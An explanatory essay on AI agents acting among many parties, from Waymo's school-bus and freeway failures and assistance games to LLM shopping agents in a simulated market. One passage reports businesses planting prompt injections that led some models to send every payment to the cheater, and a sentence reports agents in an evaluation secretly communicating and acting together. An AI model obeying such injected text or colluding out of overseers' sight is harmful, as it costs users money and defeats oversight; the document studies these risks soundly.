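If the agent includes the remote staff, it stopped correctly, one part of it consulted another, and it made a mistake. NHTSA drew the boundary this widely in its letter of 3 December 2025, *Information Request ID PE25013-1*. It defined the system under investigation as all the software, hardware, data and related systems, "on or off the vehicle", that contribute to the driving. It also asked what criteria the software or the remote staff use to decide that a car may pass a stopped bus.

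NTSB describes remote assistance as information or advice, so the car officially remains the driver. But the staff can do more than answer questions. NTSB says that after a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries, a staff member, again in Novi, called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how self-driving companies use such staff.

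The human drivers in Austin did worse than the Waymo at first, since four of them passed the bus before it did. That gives limited support to Waymo's comparison with people. But the car would have avoided this violation without anyone's help if it had followed a rule to stay stopped while any stop arm was out.

### One program in thousands of cars

Human drivers make mistakes more or less separately, but Waymos can all make the same one. Suppose a thousand vehicles each meet one stopped school bus a week. If each has a human driver with a 1% chance of passing the bus, there will be about 10 violations a week. If they are all Waymos, and their new software has a 1% chance of containing a fault that makes every car pass, the average is also 10. But there is a 99% chance of no violations and a 1% chance of a thousand a week.

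The spread depends on how closely the vehicles' mistakes go together. For $N$ vehicles with the same chance $p$ of a mistake and a correlation $\rho$ between any two of them, the variance of the number of violations is

$$Np(1-p)\left[1+(N-1)\rho\right]$$

When the cars' mistakes are uncorrelated ($\rho=0$), the standard deviation in the example is about 3. It rises to 32 when $\rho$ is only 0.1, and to 99 when all the cars fail together ($\rho=1$). Waymo's fault appeared only in certain circumstances, so the real correlation was well below 1.

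Sharing a program also has advantages. One incident is evidence about every car, so NHTSA could infer other incidents from a single news report. The fleet also encounters rare situations sooner than a single driver would. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year will encounter a situation that arises once every million miles about once in 83 years, while Waymo's fleet, at two million miles a week, will encounter it about twice a week. When engineers find a fault, they can correct it in every car within days, which isn't possible with Austin's human drivers.

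Waymo's record looks worse if the whole fleet counts as one driver. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the school district's police, told FOX 7 Austin that the district had issued more than 7,000 violations during the school year, so Waymo's 24 were a small share. But about 98% of people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. Waymo is therefore among the worst repeat offenders in the city if it counts as one driver, but probably not if each car counts separately.

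The risk to a child getting off a bus is the chance that the next vehicle fails to stop, which does not depend on how one counts drivers. To judge whether penalties work, it makes more sense to count Waymo as one driver, because the police mail each citation to the vehicle's registered owner, and Waymo owns the cars and is the only party that can change how they drive. However, Pickford's 98% is weak evidence that people learn from a citation. One person meets far fewer stopped buses than a fleet does, so most people would avoid a second citation even if they had learned nothing.

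The cars' shared program can also overload the staff who help them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and some Waymos stalled in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dead signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a person. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up and some waited too long for an answer. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and the cars send 150, then after ten minutes 500 requests are waiting and a new one takes five minutes to reach the front. Testing one car at one dead signal would not reveal this problem.

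### A policy that others help to revise

The textbook model assumes an unchanging policy, much as inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person it observes wants the same things throughout the recording. A deployed fleet does not fit this description, because its makers keep revising the policy in response to other people. If $\pi_k$ is the current software version, the next one is something like

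$$\pi_{k+1}=F(\pi_k,D_k,M_k)$$

where $D_k$ is the data from driving with the current version and $M_k$ stands for what others demand, including the school district's letters, the citations and the regulator's questions. $F$ is the company's way of turning all this into new software. For the August 2025 fault, the process took eight weeks from the first known event to the last updated car, during which the fleet drove about 16 million miles.

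Treating the policy as fixed can mislead designers and the people who deal with the system. Designers may assume they can correct nothing after deployment, and so put all their effort into testing beforehand. They may also concentrate on the decision rule and neglect what surrounds it, such as the wording of a question to remote staff. People who believe a machine will always behave as it does now have no reason to negotiate about it and can only try to keep it away. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stay off the road at school hours, but it also helped the company collect data to improve the cars.

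A defender of the textbook model can reply that each software version is still an agent over a single trip. The program does not change during the trip, so engineers can replay the trip, examine the calculation and find the fault. Waymo's engineers presumably had to do something like this to connect the new predictions with the rule about priority vehicles. The textbook model covers most of what a driver does, and nothing in the school bus case shows that it is wrong for a single trip. It becomes less accurate when a remote worker joins the trip, because the worker may answer the same question differently next time.

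One can extend the reply by treating the whole company as the agent, with software updates as its actions, complaints as its observations and $F$ as a fixed part of a larger policy. This is mathematically possible, since a policy may depend on any amount of history. But nobody wrote $F$ down. It involves engineers, a field safety committee and a safety board, and parties with other aims also influence the result. NHTSA, for example, warned Waymo by letter of penalties of up to about $139 million if it failed to respond promptly and fully. At this scale the multi-party model describes what happened more directly, though it also has to treat each organisation as if it had a single aim.

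Explaining the downfall of Cruise, Waymo's former rival, requires looking at both a single trip and the company. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet. Like Waymo's fault, this came from a rule meant to keep the car out of other people's way, and Cruise later changed the software in its whole fleet. A model of the car on that trip can explain the dragging, but not why California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. The DMV found the cars unsafe, but it also accused the company of misrepresenting their safety. Cruise disputed that accusation at the time, but in 2024 it admitted sending NHTSA a false report about the collision.

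### California's freeway ban

Waymo's freeway problems in 2026 followed a similar course to the school bus case. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway service in May after cars tried to drive through construction sites, issued a recall in June and returned to freeways in July. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the software fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

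On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction zone, which CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) places on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic in San Francisco. Waymo said that the construction zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions. On 11 November the California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones.

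The ban applies only in California, but Waymo suspended passenger rides on freeways in every market where it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It continued freeway testing with trained staff behind the wheel. The DMV had already seen Waymo take corrective actions after the incidents in May, but the cars still entered another construction zone. The DMV will now keep the ban in place until Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work.

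## Whose preferences a car acts on

Waymo wanted to sell freeway rides and many of its passengers wanted the faster route, but California's DMV put public safety first. The single-agent model requires the car to have one utility function, which could represent any of these preferences, but does not specify whose it should represent. In the fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence*, Russell and Norvig ask how much a car may annoy other drivers and how much it should soften its braking to avoid shaking up its passenger, questions they call difficult to answer in advance. The passenger and the driver behind will probably disagree about the answers, so someone must also have the authority to decide.

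At least five parties have a claim on how a car acts. Suppose an automated taxi arriving at a restaurant on a busy street can stop either at the door, where it blocks the cycle lane, or in a legal bay 150 metres away. The table gives each party an invented score for stopping at the door, with the bay counting as zero for everyone.

| Party | Score for the door | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | +3 | Avoids a walk in the rain |
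| Owner of the taxi | +1 | Finishes the trip sooner |
| Maker of the driving system | −2 | May have to pay if somebody crashes |
| Cyclists | −4 | Have to swerve into traffic |
| City | −2 | Wants the cycle lane clear |

A taxi that serves its passenger, or both its passenger and its owner, stops at the door. The five scores add up to −4, so a taxi that counts everyone equally uses the bay. If the passenger's score is multiplied by 2.5, the total becomes +0.5 and the taxi stops at the door. Duties to third parties, such as a rule against blocking cycle lanes, can settle this case in advance, but the parties will also disagree in many cases where every option is legal.

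### Learning what one passenger wants

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with one person and one machine, and assume that the machine does not yet know what the person wants. Their model, now usually called an assistance game, has a set of states $\mathcal S$ and a discount factor, like a Markov decision process. But a human and a robot both act, and the next state depends on the human's action $a^H$ and the robot's action $a^R$. The other elements are

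- a set $\Theta$ of preferences that the human might have, one of which, $\theta$, is correct;
- a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, which both of them receive;
- a probability distribution $P_0(s_0,\theta)$ over starting states and preferences, which both of them know.

The human knows $\theta$ and the robot does not. The robot always aims to maximise the human's reward, and it gets better at this as it learns $\theta$. It does not adopt her desires as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee, it should help her get some rather than want coffee for itself.

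Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about making paperclips and staples whose numbers also work for a commuter teaching her car to drive. Let $\theta$, between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to speed, and $1-\theta$ the weight she gives to comfort. First she drives one trip herself, on which she can gain 2 points of speed, 2 of comfort or 1 of each. The car then drives her for several months, over which it can gain 90 points of speed, 90 of comfort or 50 of each. Before her trip, the car treats every value of $\theta$ as equally likely.

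Suppose her $\theta$ is 0.52. If she ignored the car, she would drive fast, because 2 × 0.52 = 1.04 is slightly more than the 1 point she gets from a balanced drive. A car that expects her to drive this way learns only that $\theta$ is above 0.5. It estimates $\theta$ at 0.75 and drives fast for months, which is worth 90 × 0.52 = 46.8 to her. If she instead drives in a balanced way, giving up 0.04 points, the car infers that she cares about both, and its months of driving are worth 50 to her.

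Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act as they would alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always the best way to teach a machine. In one test, a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable. From the most efficient route, it could learn where the highest reward was but little else. A route chosen to teach the robot passed both valuable areas, and from it the robot got a better picture of the whole grid.

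In the commuting example, most of the gain comes from watching her drive. Averaged over every value of $\theta$, a car that learns nothing from her trip earns her 50 points. It earns her 67.5 if it watches her drive as she would alone, and 67.8 if she teaches it. Teaching helps more than watching only when her preferences are near the middle of the range.

Russell, a co-author, explains in *If We Succeed* (2022) how this differs from the standard model, in which the objective is fixed and known. If the car could never learn more about $\theta$, it could replace the uncertain reward with its average and maximise that like any textbook agent, so it would always drive in the balanced way. This replacement is invalid when the car can still gather evidence. A passenger who presses the stop button also provides evidence about her preferences, and Russell cites a proof that a machine uncertain about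 them has no incentive to prevent her from switching it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an assistance game, which has two parties, reduces to a single-agent problem. In the reduction, a coordinator gives the human and the robot their policies before the human learns $\theta$. Both receive the same reward, so the coordinator has only one total to maximise. Its problem is a partially observed Markov decision process with $|\mathcal S|\times|\Theta|$ hidden states, and the robot needs only the current state and its belief about $\theta$ to act optimally. This supports the defence of the textbook model. But a real passenger and her car have no coordinator, so their policies may still not fit together.

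The coordinator must also compare many plans, because each must specify what the human would do for every possible $\theta$. With 3 actions and 10 possible preferences, there are $3^{10}$ = 59,049 plans for her next action alone. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth by using the fact that the human has full information. Their method also does not assume that she acts rationally. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human taught the robot through her actions, the robot interpreted them as teaching, and she got more of what she wanted.

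The reward still represents only the commuter's preferences. Her $\theta$ can include concern for cyclists, but only as much as she has, so her car will learn to give them as much or as little room as she prefers.

### Several people, and reasons to mislead the car

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending their model to a group of people with competing objectives. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020) defines such a game, in which one machine assists $N$ people who may want very different things. In the version it analyses, the machine maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs, but each person cares only about their own. The reduction to one coordinator depended on a shared reward, so it doesn't apply here, and people may have a reason to mislead the machine.

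Suppose Ana and Ben share a taxi on an open road. Ana wants to travel at 90 km/h and Ben at 70. Each has a loss of $(\text{gap}/10)^2$, where the gap is the difference in km/h between the taxi's speed and the speed they want. The speed that minimises their total loss is the average, 80, at which each loses 1. If the taxi asks them what they prefer and Ana claims 110, the average becomes 90. She now loses nothing and Ben loses 4. Ben can respond by claiming a lower speed, after which the taxi can learn little from either report about what they want.

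Gibbard's theorem, a result from voting theory, shows that this problem is hard to avoid. Any deterministic procedure that turns people's choices into a collective outcome must have at least one of three faults: one person can dictate the result, only two outcomes are possible, or somebody's best choice sometimes depends on what the others choose. If three passengers each name a preferred speed, the taxi could drive at the middle one, and nobody could get a speed they liked better by exaggerating. This method avoids all three faults only because the passengers' preferences lie along a single line. It would not work for choosing between routes that differ in cost, speed and scenery.

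Fickinger and colleagues avoid the theorem's conclusion by letting people act before the machine. Each person first does some work for their own benefit, which also demonstrates their preferences, and the machine then adds to everyone's payoff. They report a mechanism of this kind that has no dictator, allows more than two outcomes, and makes honesty each person's best strategy whatever the others do.

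People lose more by lying when the taxi learns their preferences from demonstrations. If it learned Ana's preference from how she drives her own car, she would have to drive at 110 to claim 110, and lose 4 on that trip to gain 1 in the taxi. With simple averaging, she would still benefit from a small exaggeration. If she drove at 94, the taxi would travel at 82. She would lose 0.16 on her own trip and 0.64 in the taxi, a total of 0.80, compared with 1 if she were honest. The method for combining people's preferences therefore needs careful design, even when lying has a downside.

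A robotaxi also affects people it meets only once, and they can mislead it through their behaviour. In simulation, Schwarting and colleagues' car turned in front of altruistic drivers. If a robotaxi does the same, a driver can get priority by appearing more selfish than she is.

Russell says that assistance games can include several people and several robots, but he leaves how a machine should decide when its actions affect more than one person as a question for further research. Economists and moral philosophers have long studied the same question. He names three difficulties, and each has an equivalent on the road. Some people have malicious preferences, like a passenger who enjoys frightening cyclists. Other preferences are relative, such as wanting to get ahead of the car in the next lane. And comparing the strength of different people's preferences requires a common scale, which Schwarting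 and colleagues' formula also lacked when it combined two drivers' rewards.

### One choice or a hundred thousand

A driver rarely has to make a life-or-death choice, while the maker of a driving system decides how every car using it will act in such cases. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, argues that this difference affects how much risk a car should take. She calls the question of whom a machine stands in for the "moral proxy problem". It may be a low-level agent, such as the machine's user or the driver it replaces, or a high-level agent, such as a designer or regulator who controls many machines at once.

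In her example, a self-driving car in the left lane of a British dual carriageway approaches a person stumbling at the roadside. Another car, carrying two people, is coming up behind in the right lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3% chance of killing the person at the roadside. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1% chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way. Staying causes 0.003 deaths on average, and changing lanes causes 0.002.

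Thoma expects that many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in their lane to rule out killing two people. That choice is risk-averse, since it accepts a worse average outcome to avoid the worst one, and she considers it neither irrational nor immoral. Designers, however, usually follow the textbook rule of maximising the expected performance measure. If that measure counts every death equally, the car always changes lanes.

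A designer makes many such choices at once. Thoma considers 100,000 independent choices, all decided the same way. The table also includes two smaller numbers of choices for comparison. Its last column shows the chance that always changing lanes would lead to more deaths than always staying in lane.

| Number of choices | Expected deaths if cars stay | Expected deaths if they change lanes | Chance that changing lanes is worse |
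|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 30 | 20 | 11% |
| 100,000 | 300 | 200 | About 0.01% |

Over 100,000 choices, changing lanes is almost certain to save lives, and Thoma concludes that it would be unreasonable for a designer to have the cars stay in their lane. A car acting for its user may therefore be risk-averse, while a car acting for its designer should maximise the expected number of lives saved, even in the same situation.

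The argument depends on how many such choices there are. With 1,000 choices, a designer whose cars change lanes still has about a one in four chance of a higher death toll, so her position is closer to a single driver's. A company with a small fleet may never face 100,000 close calls of one kind.

It also assumes that the cars' errors are independent, but Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses partly because they shared a fault. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the software misjudges approaching cars, so that the true risk of a fatal crash when changing lanes is 0.2%. In that case, about 400 people would die in 100,000 lane changes, compared with 300 if the cars stayed in their lanes. Making more lane changes does not reduce this one in ten chance, because all the cars share the error. Changing lanes still leads to fewer expected deaths, at 220, but a cautious designer now has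 the same kind of reason as a cautious driver to prefer staying.

A designer could keep the textbook model by building the driver's caution into the utility function, but would then have to change what the numbers mean. If killing two people counts as more than three times as bad as killing one, the car maximises expected utility by staying. Thoma anticipates this reply and objects that if the function measures how bad the outcomes are, and every life is equally valuable, two deaths are exactly twice as bad as one. Cars using the modified function would also kill about 100 more people over 100,000 choices.

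The people at risk also have a reason to reject the driver's caution. Someone equally likely to be the person at the roadside or either person in the other car has a 0.1% chance of dying if the self-driving car stays in its lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes lanes. She should therefore want it to change lanes, even if it faces the choice only once. Staying mainly serves a driver's wish not to cause two deaths. This weakens the case for risk aversion in this example, though not necessarily where users bear the risk themselves.

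Thoma accepts that either answer has drawbacks. If cars act for their users, designers have to accept extra deaths they could prevent. If cars act for designers or regulators, users have to live with choices they would not have made, and companies or governments gain control over decisions that individuals used to make. She also thinks this makes it harder to divide responsibility between users and designers, because it seems unfair to blame someone for a choice that makes sense only from another party's position. If the agent is the whole driving system, as NHTSA defined it in the school bus case, the designer's perspective seems more natural.

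### Cars people approve of and cars they would buy

When a crash might kill the passenger, users have a stronger reason to disagree with designers. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan studied this conflict in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), later published in *Science*. According to *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021), they carried out six surveys. Most people strongly supported cars that would minimise total deaths, but were much less willing to buy one. They also suspected that real cars would minimise deaths less than they should. Their support for minimising deaths fell when they imagined a co-worker or family member in the car with them.

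These answers are consistent. Suppose a car that always protects its occupants cuts its owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million but adds a total of 3 in a million to other people's risk. Each buyer is safer in a protective car, whatever other people buy. But if everyone buys one, each person's risk rises by 2 in a million on average. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and a buyer can sensibly approve of a rule for everyone that she would not follow alone. Thoma notes a similar argument that all users could accept mandatory settings because each would be better off. Her lane-change case is different, because a cautious driver gains nothing when other cars take the risk.

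Survey respondents answered questions about imagined purchases, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would pay for. Robotaxi passengers do not buy the car and can choose only whether to ride in it.

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, objects to basing the ethics of self-driving cars on dilemmas derived from the trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The bystander makes one choice and knows exactly what will happen. Roff argues that a self-driving car will most likely use a partially observed Markov decision process, so it will make a long series of choices under uncertainty. To teach it a response to trolley cases, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right answer each time, but people disagree about what the right answers are.

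Roff thinks the important question is what the car's value function rewards, including how engineers trade off conflicting objectives such as saving energy and keeping passengers comfortable. She also asks who benefits from the cars. Retailers might use them to deliver goods to wealthy customers, while people in poor areas far from a supermarket might not be able to afford the service.

She is right about how the cars work, but the conflict in the surveys can arise without a trolley case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaving a cyclist an extra 20 cm lowers her risk of death by 3 in a billion and raises the passenger's by 1 in a billion, because the car is closer to oncoming traffic. No single pass involves a choice between two lives, but over a billion passes the extra room saves three cyclists and leads to one more passenger's death. The weights in the value function determine how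 much room the car leaves, and therefore who bears the risk. Survey answers may be some guide to what passengers will accept, but they do not settle what the weights should be.

### Two cars with two passengers

In the examples so far, one machine had to weigh several people's preferences. If each person has their own machine, the machines also have to deal with one another. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) analyses this case. A delegation game has one agent for each principal, and only the agents act. The agents maximise one set of utility functions, and a separate set represents what the principals want.

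In the paper's example, two automated cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront road. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. The passengers have their own preferences. Each pair of scores below lists the first car's or passenger's score, then the second's.

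| First car | Second car | Cars' scores | Passengers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autobahn | Autobahn | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Autobahn | Beachfront | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Beachfront | Autobahn | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Beachfront | Beachfront | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. The passengers get 2 and 3, although they could have had 4 and 6. The main fault is that the first car pursues the wrong objective, since its passenger prefers the beachfront. Sourbut and colleagues call this a failure of control. If each car pursued its own passenger's preferences, there would be an equilibrium in which the first took the beachfront, the second took the autobahn, and both passengers got their best result.

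Suppose that the passengers want exactly what the cars maximise. Control is then perfect, but both cars still take the autobahn and each passenger gets 3. If the cars took turns on the beachfront road, each passenger would average 4. This is a failure of cooperation, and aligning either car more closely with its passenger would not fix it. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two players and two actions, the only equilibrium is almost as far below the best outcome as the paper's scale allows, even though each agent serves its principal perfectly.

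They divide each kind of failure further, into alignment (whether the preferences match) and capability (whether the agents are competent enough to satisfy them). To measure the alignment between an agent and its principal, they first put the two utility functions on a common scale. In their experiments, they shift each one so that its average is zero and then divide it by its length as a vector. Writing $u_\nu$ for the agent's rescaled utility and $\hat u_\nu$ for the principal's, the alignment is

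$$IA=1-\tfrac12\,\lVert\hat u_\nu-u_\nu\rVert$$

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. On the numbers in the table, the first car scores 0.24 and the second 0.90. An agent's capability is the share of attainable utility it gets, given what the other agents do. Both cars have a capability of 1 because each makes its best response, so the first car's problem is its objective, not its driving.

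Sourbut and colleagues also found that principals in randomly generated games did better as each kind of alignment and capability improved. Alignment mattered more than capability in the small games, where coordinating was easy. Alignment was much easier to estimate from limited observations, because judging capability requires knowing what the agents could have achieved instead.

Rescaling does not solve Russell's problem of comparing people's preferences. Even if every agent is perfectly aligned and capable and they all cooperate fully, Sourbut and colleagues can guarantee only that nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. The agents may still miss the outcome with the highest total for their principals. The scale of each passenger's scores, like that of the merging drivers' rewards, is arbitrary but affects the total. If the cars' utility functions weight the passengers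 differently from the total that people care about, the cars will favour the wrong passenger.

Sourbut and colleagues' model leaves out much of ordinary traffic. It pairs each principal with exactly one agent, but a robotaxi acts for both a passenger and a company, and a pedestrian makes her own choices without a machine acting for her. The researchers list extending the model to both cases as future work.

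### A single score for many parties

In *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) propose a measure of misalignment that covers any mixture of people and machines, so it can include pedestrians. It starts from the chance that two randomly chosen members of a group have incompatible goals. The score is 0 if everyone agrees and about 0.5 if a large group is split evenly between two completely conflicting goals.

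People can agree about some matters and not others, so Kierans and colleagues calculate a score for each of $m$ problem areas and take the average:

$$M=\frac1m\sum_{p=1}^{m}\ \operatorname*{avg}_{i\neq j}\ c_p(i,j)\sqrt{w_p^i\,w_p^j}$$

Here $c_p(i,j)$ is the probability that the goals of $i$ and $j$ conflict in area $p$, and $w_p^i$, between 0 and 1, is how much $i$ cares about that area. If either does not care about it, the pair adds nothing to the score.

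One case study by Kierans and colleagues is a scene from the CARLA driving simulator in which a pedestrian unexpectedly appears in front of an automated car. The eight problem areas are the events that CARLA penalises, such as collisions, running red lights and blocking the route. The car and the pedestrian share the goal of avoiding all eight, but their goals may conflict over how to do so, for instance over which of them should move out of the way. The researchers derived the car's weights from CARLA's penalties and estimated the pedestrian's. The weight for hitting a pedestrian is 0.50 for the car and 0.99 for the pedestrian, while the weight for keeping to an appropriate speed is 0.30 for the car and 0.01 for the pedestrian.

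Kierans and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents in varying proportions of cars and pedestrians. Misalignment was highest with equal numbers of each, but it stayed low even when they assumed that every pair of goals conflicted completely. With their weights, the score for an equal mixture is 0.11, compared with 0.50 if every agent gave every area full weight. The researchers attribute the low scores to the many areas with low weights.

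The average therefore hides the most serious conflict. The area of pedestrian collisions alone scores 0.35. Adding eight more areas that nobody cares about would halve the overall score to 0.05 without making anyone safer, so the choice of areas can make a dangerous encounter seem to involve little conflict. The separate scores are more useful because an engineer can use them to see where the parties conflict.

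The conflict probabilities in this case study are also assumptions, not measurements of how pedestrians and cars behave. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that the measure leaves out differences in power. It counts the car and the pedestrian equally, although a collision could kill the pedestrian and only dent the car.

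## Software agents that buy and negotiate for people

Software agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can discuss terms, make offers and pay. Some already browse shops for customers, and others answer customers for businesses. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) point out that designers of both kinds of agent implicitly assume that the other side isn't using one. This assumption is close to the single-agent model, because it makes the shop or the customer part of the environment. The researchers, nearly all at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which agents act for both sides.

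### A market of simulated restaurants

Each customer's agent receives a request, such as a plate of crispy flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. It can search a directory, exchange messages with businesses' agents and pay for an order one of them proposes. It starts without information about which restaurants meet the request or what they charge, and the restaurants' agents start without the customer's budget. The smaller market has 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger has 100 customers and 300 businesses. A second version replaces the restaurants with contractors.

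Bansal and colleagues measure how well customer $i$ does from transaction $j$ as

$$U_{ij}=V_iF_{ij}-P_j$$

Here $P_j$ is the price, and $F_{ij}$ is 1 if the order includes every item and amenity the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. $V_i$, the value of a complete order, is twice the average price of the items. If a meal costs $20 on average, $V_i$ is $40. Paying $18 at a suitable restaurant is then worth $22 to the customer, while paying $15 at one without the requested live music is worth −$15. Consumer welfare is the sum of these amounts over all completed transactions. It leaves out the businesses' earnings, so a restaurant's agent that negotiated a higher price for its principal would lower the score.

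The models included OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and several smaller open models. When the directory returned the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. With an ordinary keyword search, the proprietary models still did better than a shopper who ignored amenities and bought from the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

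Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. As the list grew from three results to a hundred, welfare fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Bansal and colleagues suspect that agents with long lists approach more unsuitable businesses, receive poor proposals early and accept them.

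### The first offer and the false award

In a test with three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the first, second and third search results about equally often. But models strongly favoured the first proposal to arrive, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and usually accepting the third in almost none. In some conditions GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the first proposal every time, so they never compared it with another.

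Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gives a business a 10 to 30 times advantage. The advantage was only 4.5 times for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where the model accepted the first proposal in 60% of cases and the third in 13.3%. Accepting the first proposal does not hurt the customer when the proposals are equally good, but Bansal and colleagues warn that businesses would gain more from replying quickly than from offering better food or lower prices. The experiment did not show this, because its businesses did not learn from lost sales.

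The researchers also had some businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed false awards or 50,000 satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, text disguised as an instruction to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too, though strong prompt injection had some effect on Gemini. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business. False credentials and popularity claims also worked on the small models.

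### When sellers learn the habit

An agent can score well in a market with fixed prices through a habit that sellers would exploit. Suppose an agent may pay up to $30 for an item. Half the sellers charge $18 and half charge $22, and the delay from waiting for a second quote costs the customer $3. Even after a quote of $22, a second quote saves only $2 on average, so the agent should take the first acceptable offer. It then pays $20 on average and leaves the customer $10 better off. An agent that always gets two quotes pays $19 on average, but after the cost of the delay, the customer is only $8 better off.

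If sellers learn that the first agent never compares prices, each can raise its price until the agent starts to refuse. They all then charge $30, and the customer gains nothing. If sellers know that an agent always gets two quotes, they have to undercut each other. When the item costs them $16 to supply, the price falls to about $16, and the customer gains $11 after accounting for the delay.

| Agent's habit | Gain with fixed prices | Gain once sellers know the habit |
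|---|---|---|
| Takes the first acceptable offer | $10 | $0 |
| Always gets two quotes | $8 | $11 |

A test against fixed prices therefore ranks the two agents in the wrong order. New data would not reveal the mistake, because once every seller charges $30, a second quote costs $3 and saves nothing, so accepting the first offer still looks best. Like the taxis' share of two thirds in the first section, accepting the first offer is performatively stable but not performatively optimal. To do better, the agent has to commit to getting two quotes before it sees the first price, and sellers have to know that it will.

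A popular model may shop for millions of people, so its buying habits are worth more to a seller than those of one shopper. This puts the model in the same position as the taxi fleet.

The single-agent model can account for sellers' responses if the tester includes them in the environment, but the tester would then need sellers that learn, or a good model of how they learn. Most tests of shopping agents have neither. According to *PriceBench* (2026), well-known tests such as WebShop and TravelPlanner check whether an agent can use a website or stay within a budget. Bansal and colleagues suggest repeated trading as an extension of their own market, which contains many agents but none that has to adapt.

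*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) simulates repeated trading in markets where sellers know more than buyers. In one setting, buyers' agents kept going back to sellers even though the agents earned less on average than they would have by staying away. A seller can overcharge such buyers without losing them.

Testers can also be wrong about whether agents are isolated from one another. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents supposed to be isolated during an evaluation had communicated and acted together.

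### Later tests with newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the whole Magentic experiment, but newer tests find related weaknesses. *PriceBench* measures how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, but only after a model has shown that it does not simply take the first proposal. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a marketing cue as the extra price it can offset. If a badge makes an agent as willing to buy at $22 as it would be at $20 without the badge, the cue is worth $2. The agents in that audit also strongly favoured whatever came first.

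Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, published in May 2026, looks more closely at bargaining. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiate over one product for up to ten rounds. Each has a private limit, and the seller opens with a price above the buyer's. If $b$ is the most the buyer would pay, $s$ the least the seller would accept and $p$ the final price, the buyer's share of the available gain is

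$$\frac{b-p}{b-s}$$

If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $98 gives the buyer $2 of the $40 between those limits, a share of 0.05. GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal, but their average shares were at or near zero. Telling the agents to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's share the most, by 0.12, or $4.80 in this example.

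To separate skill from luck, Microsoft Research also compared each step with what a reasonable negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of tasks and got a poor price. The other three usually gathered information and made counteroffers, but still got poor prices in about 90% of tasks. Gemini 3 Flash played every seller and did just as badly when it was also the buyer, so a gap in ability between buyer and seller cannot fully explain the results. Making the first offer may have given the seller an advantage. The buyers also had no other seller to choose from, so the results may overstate what shoppers would lose in a competitive market.

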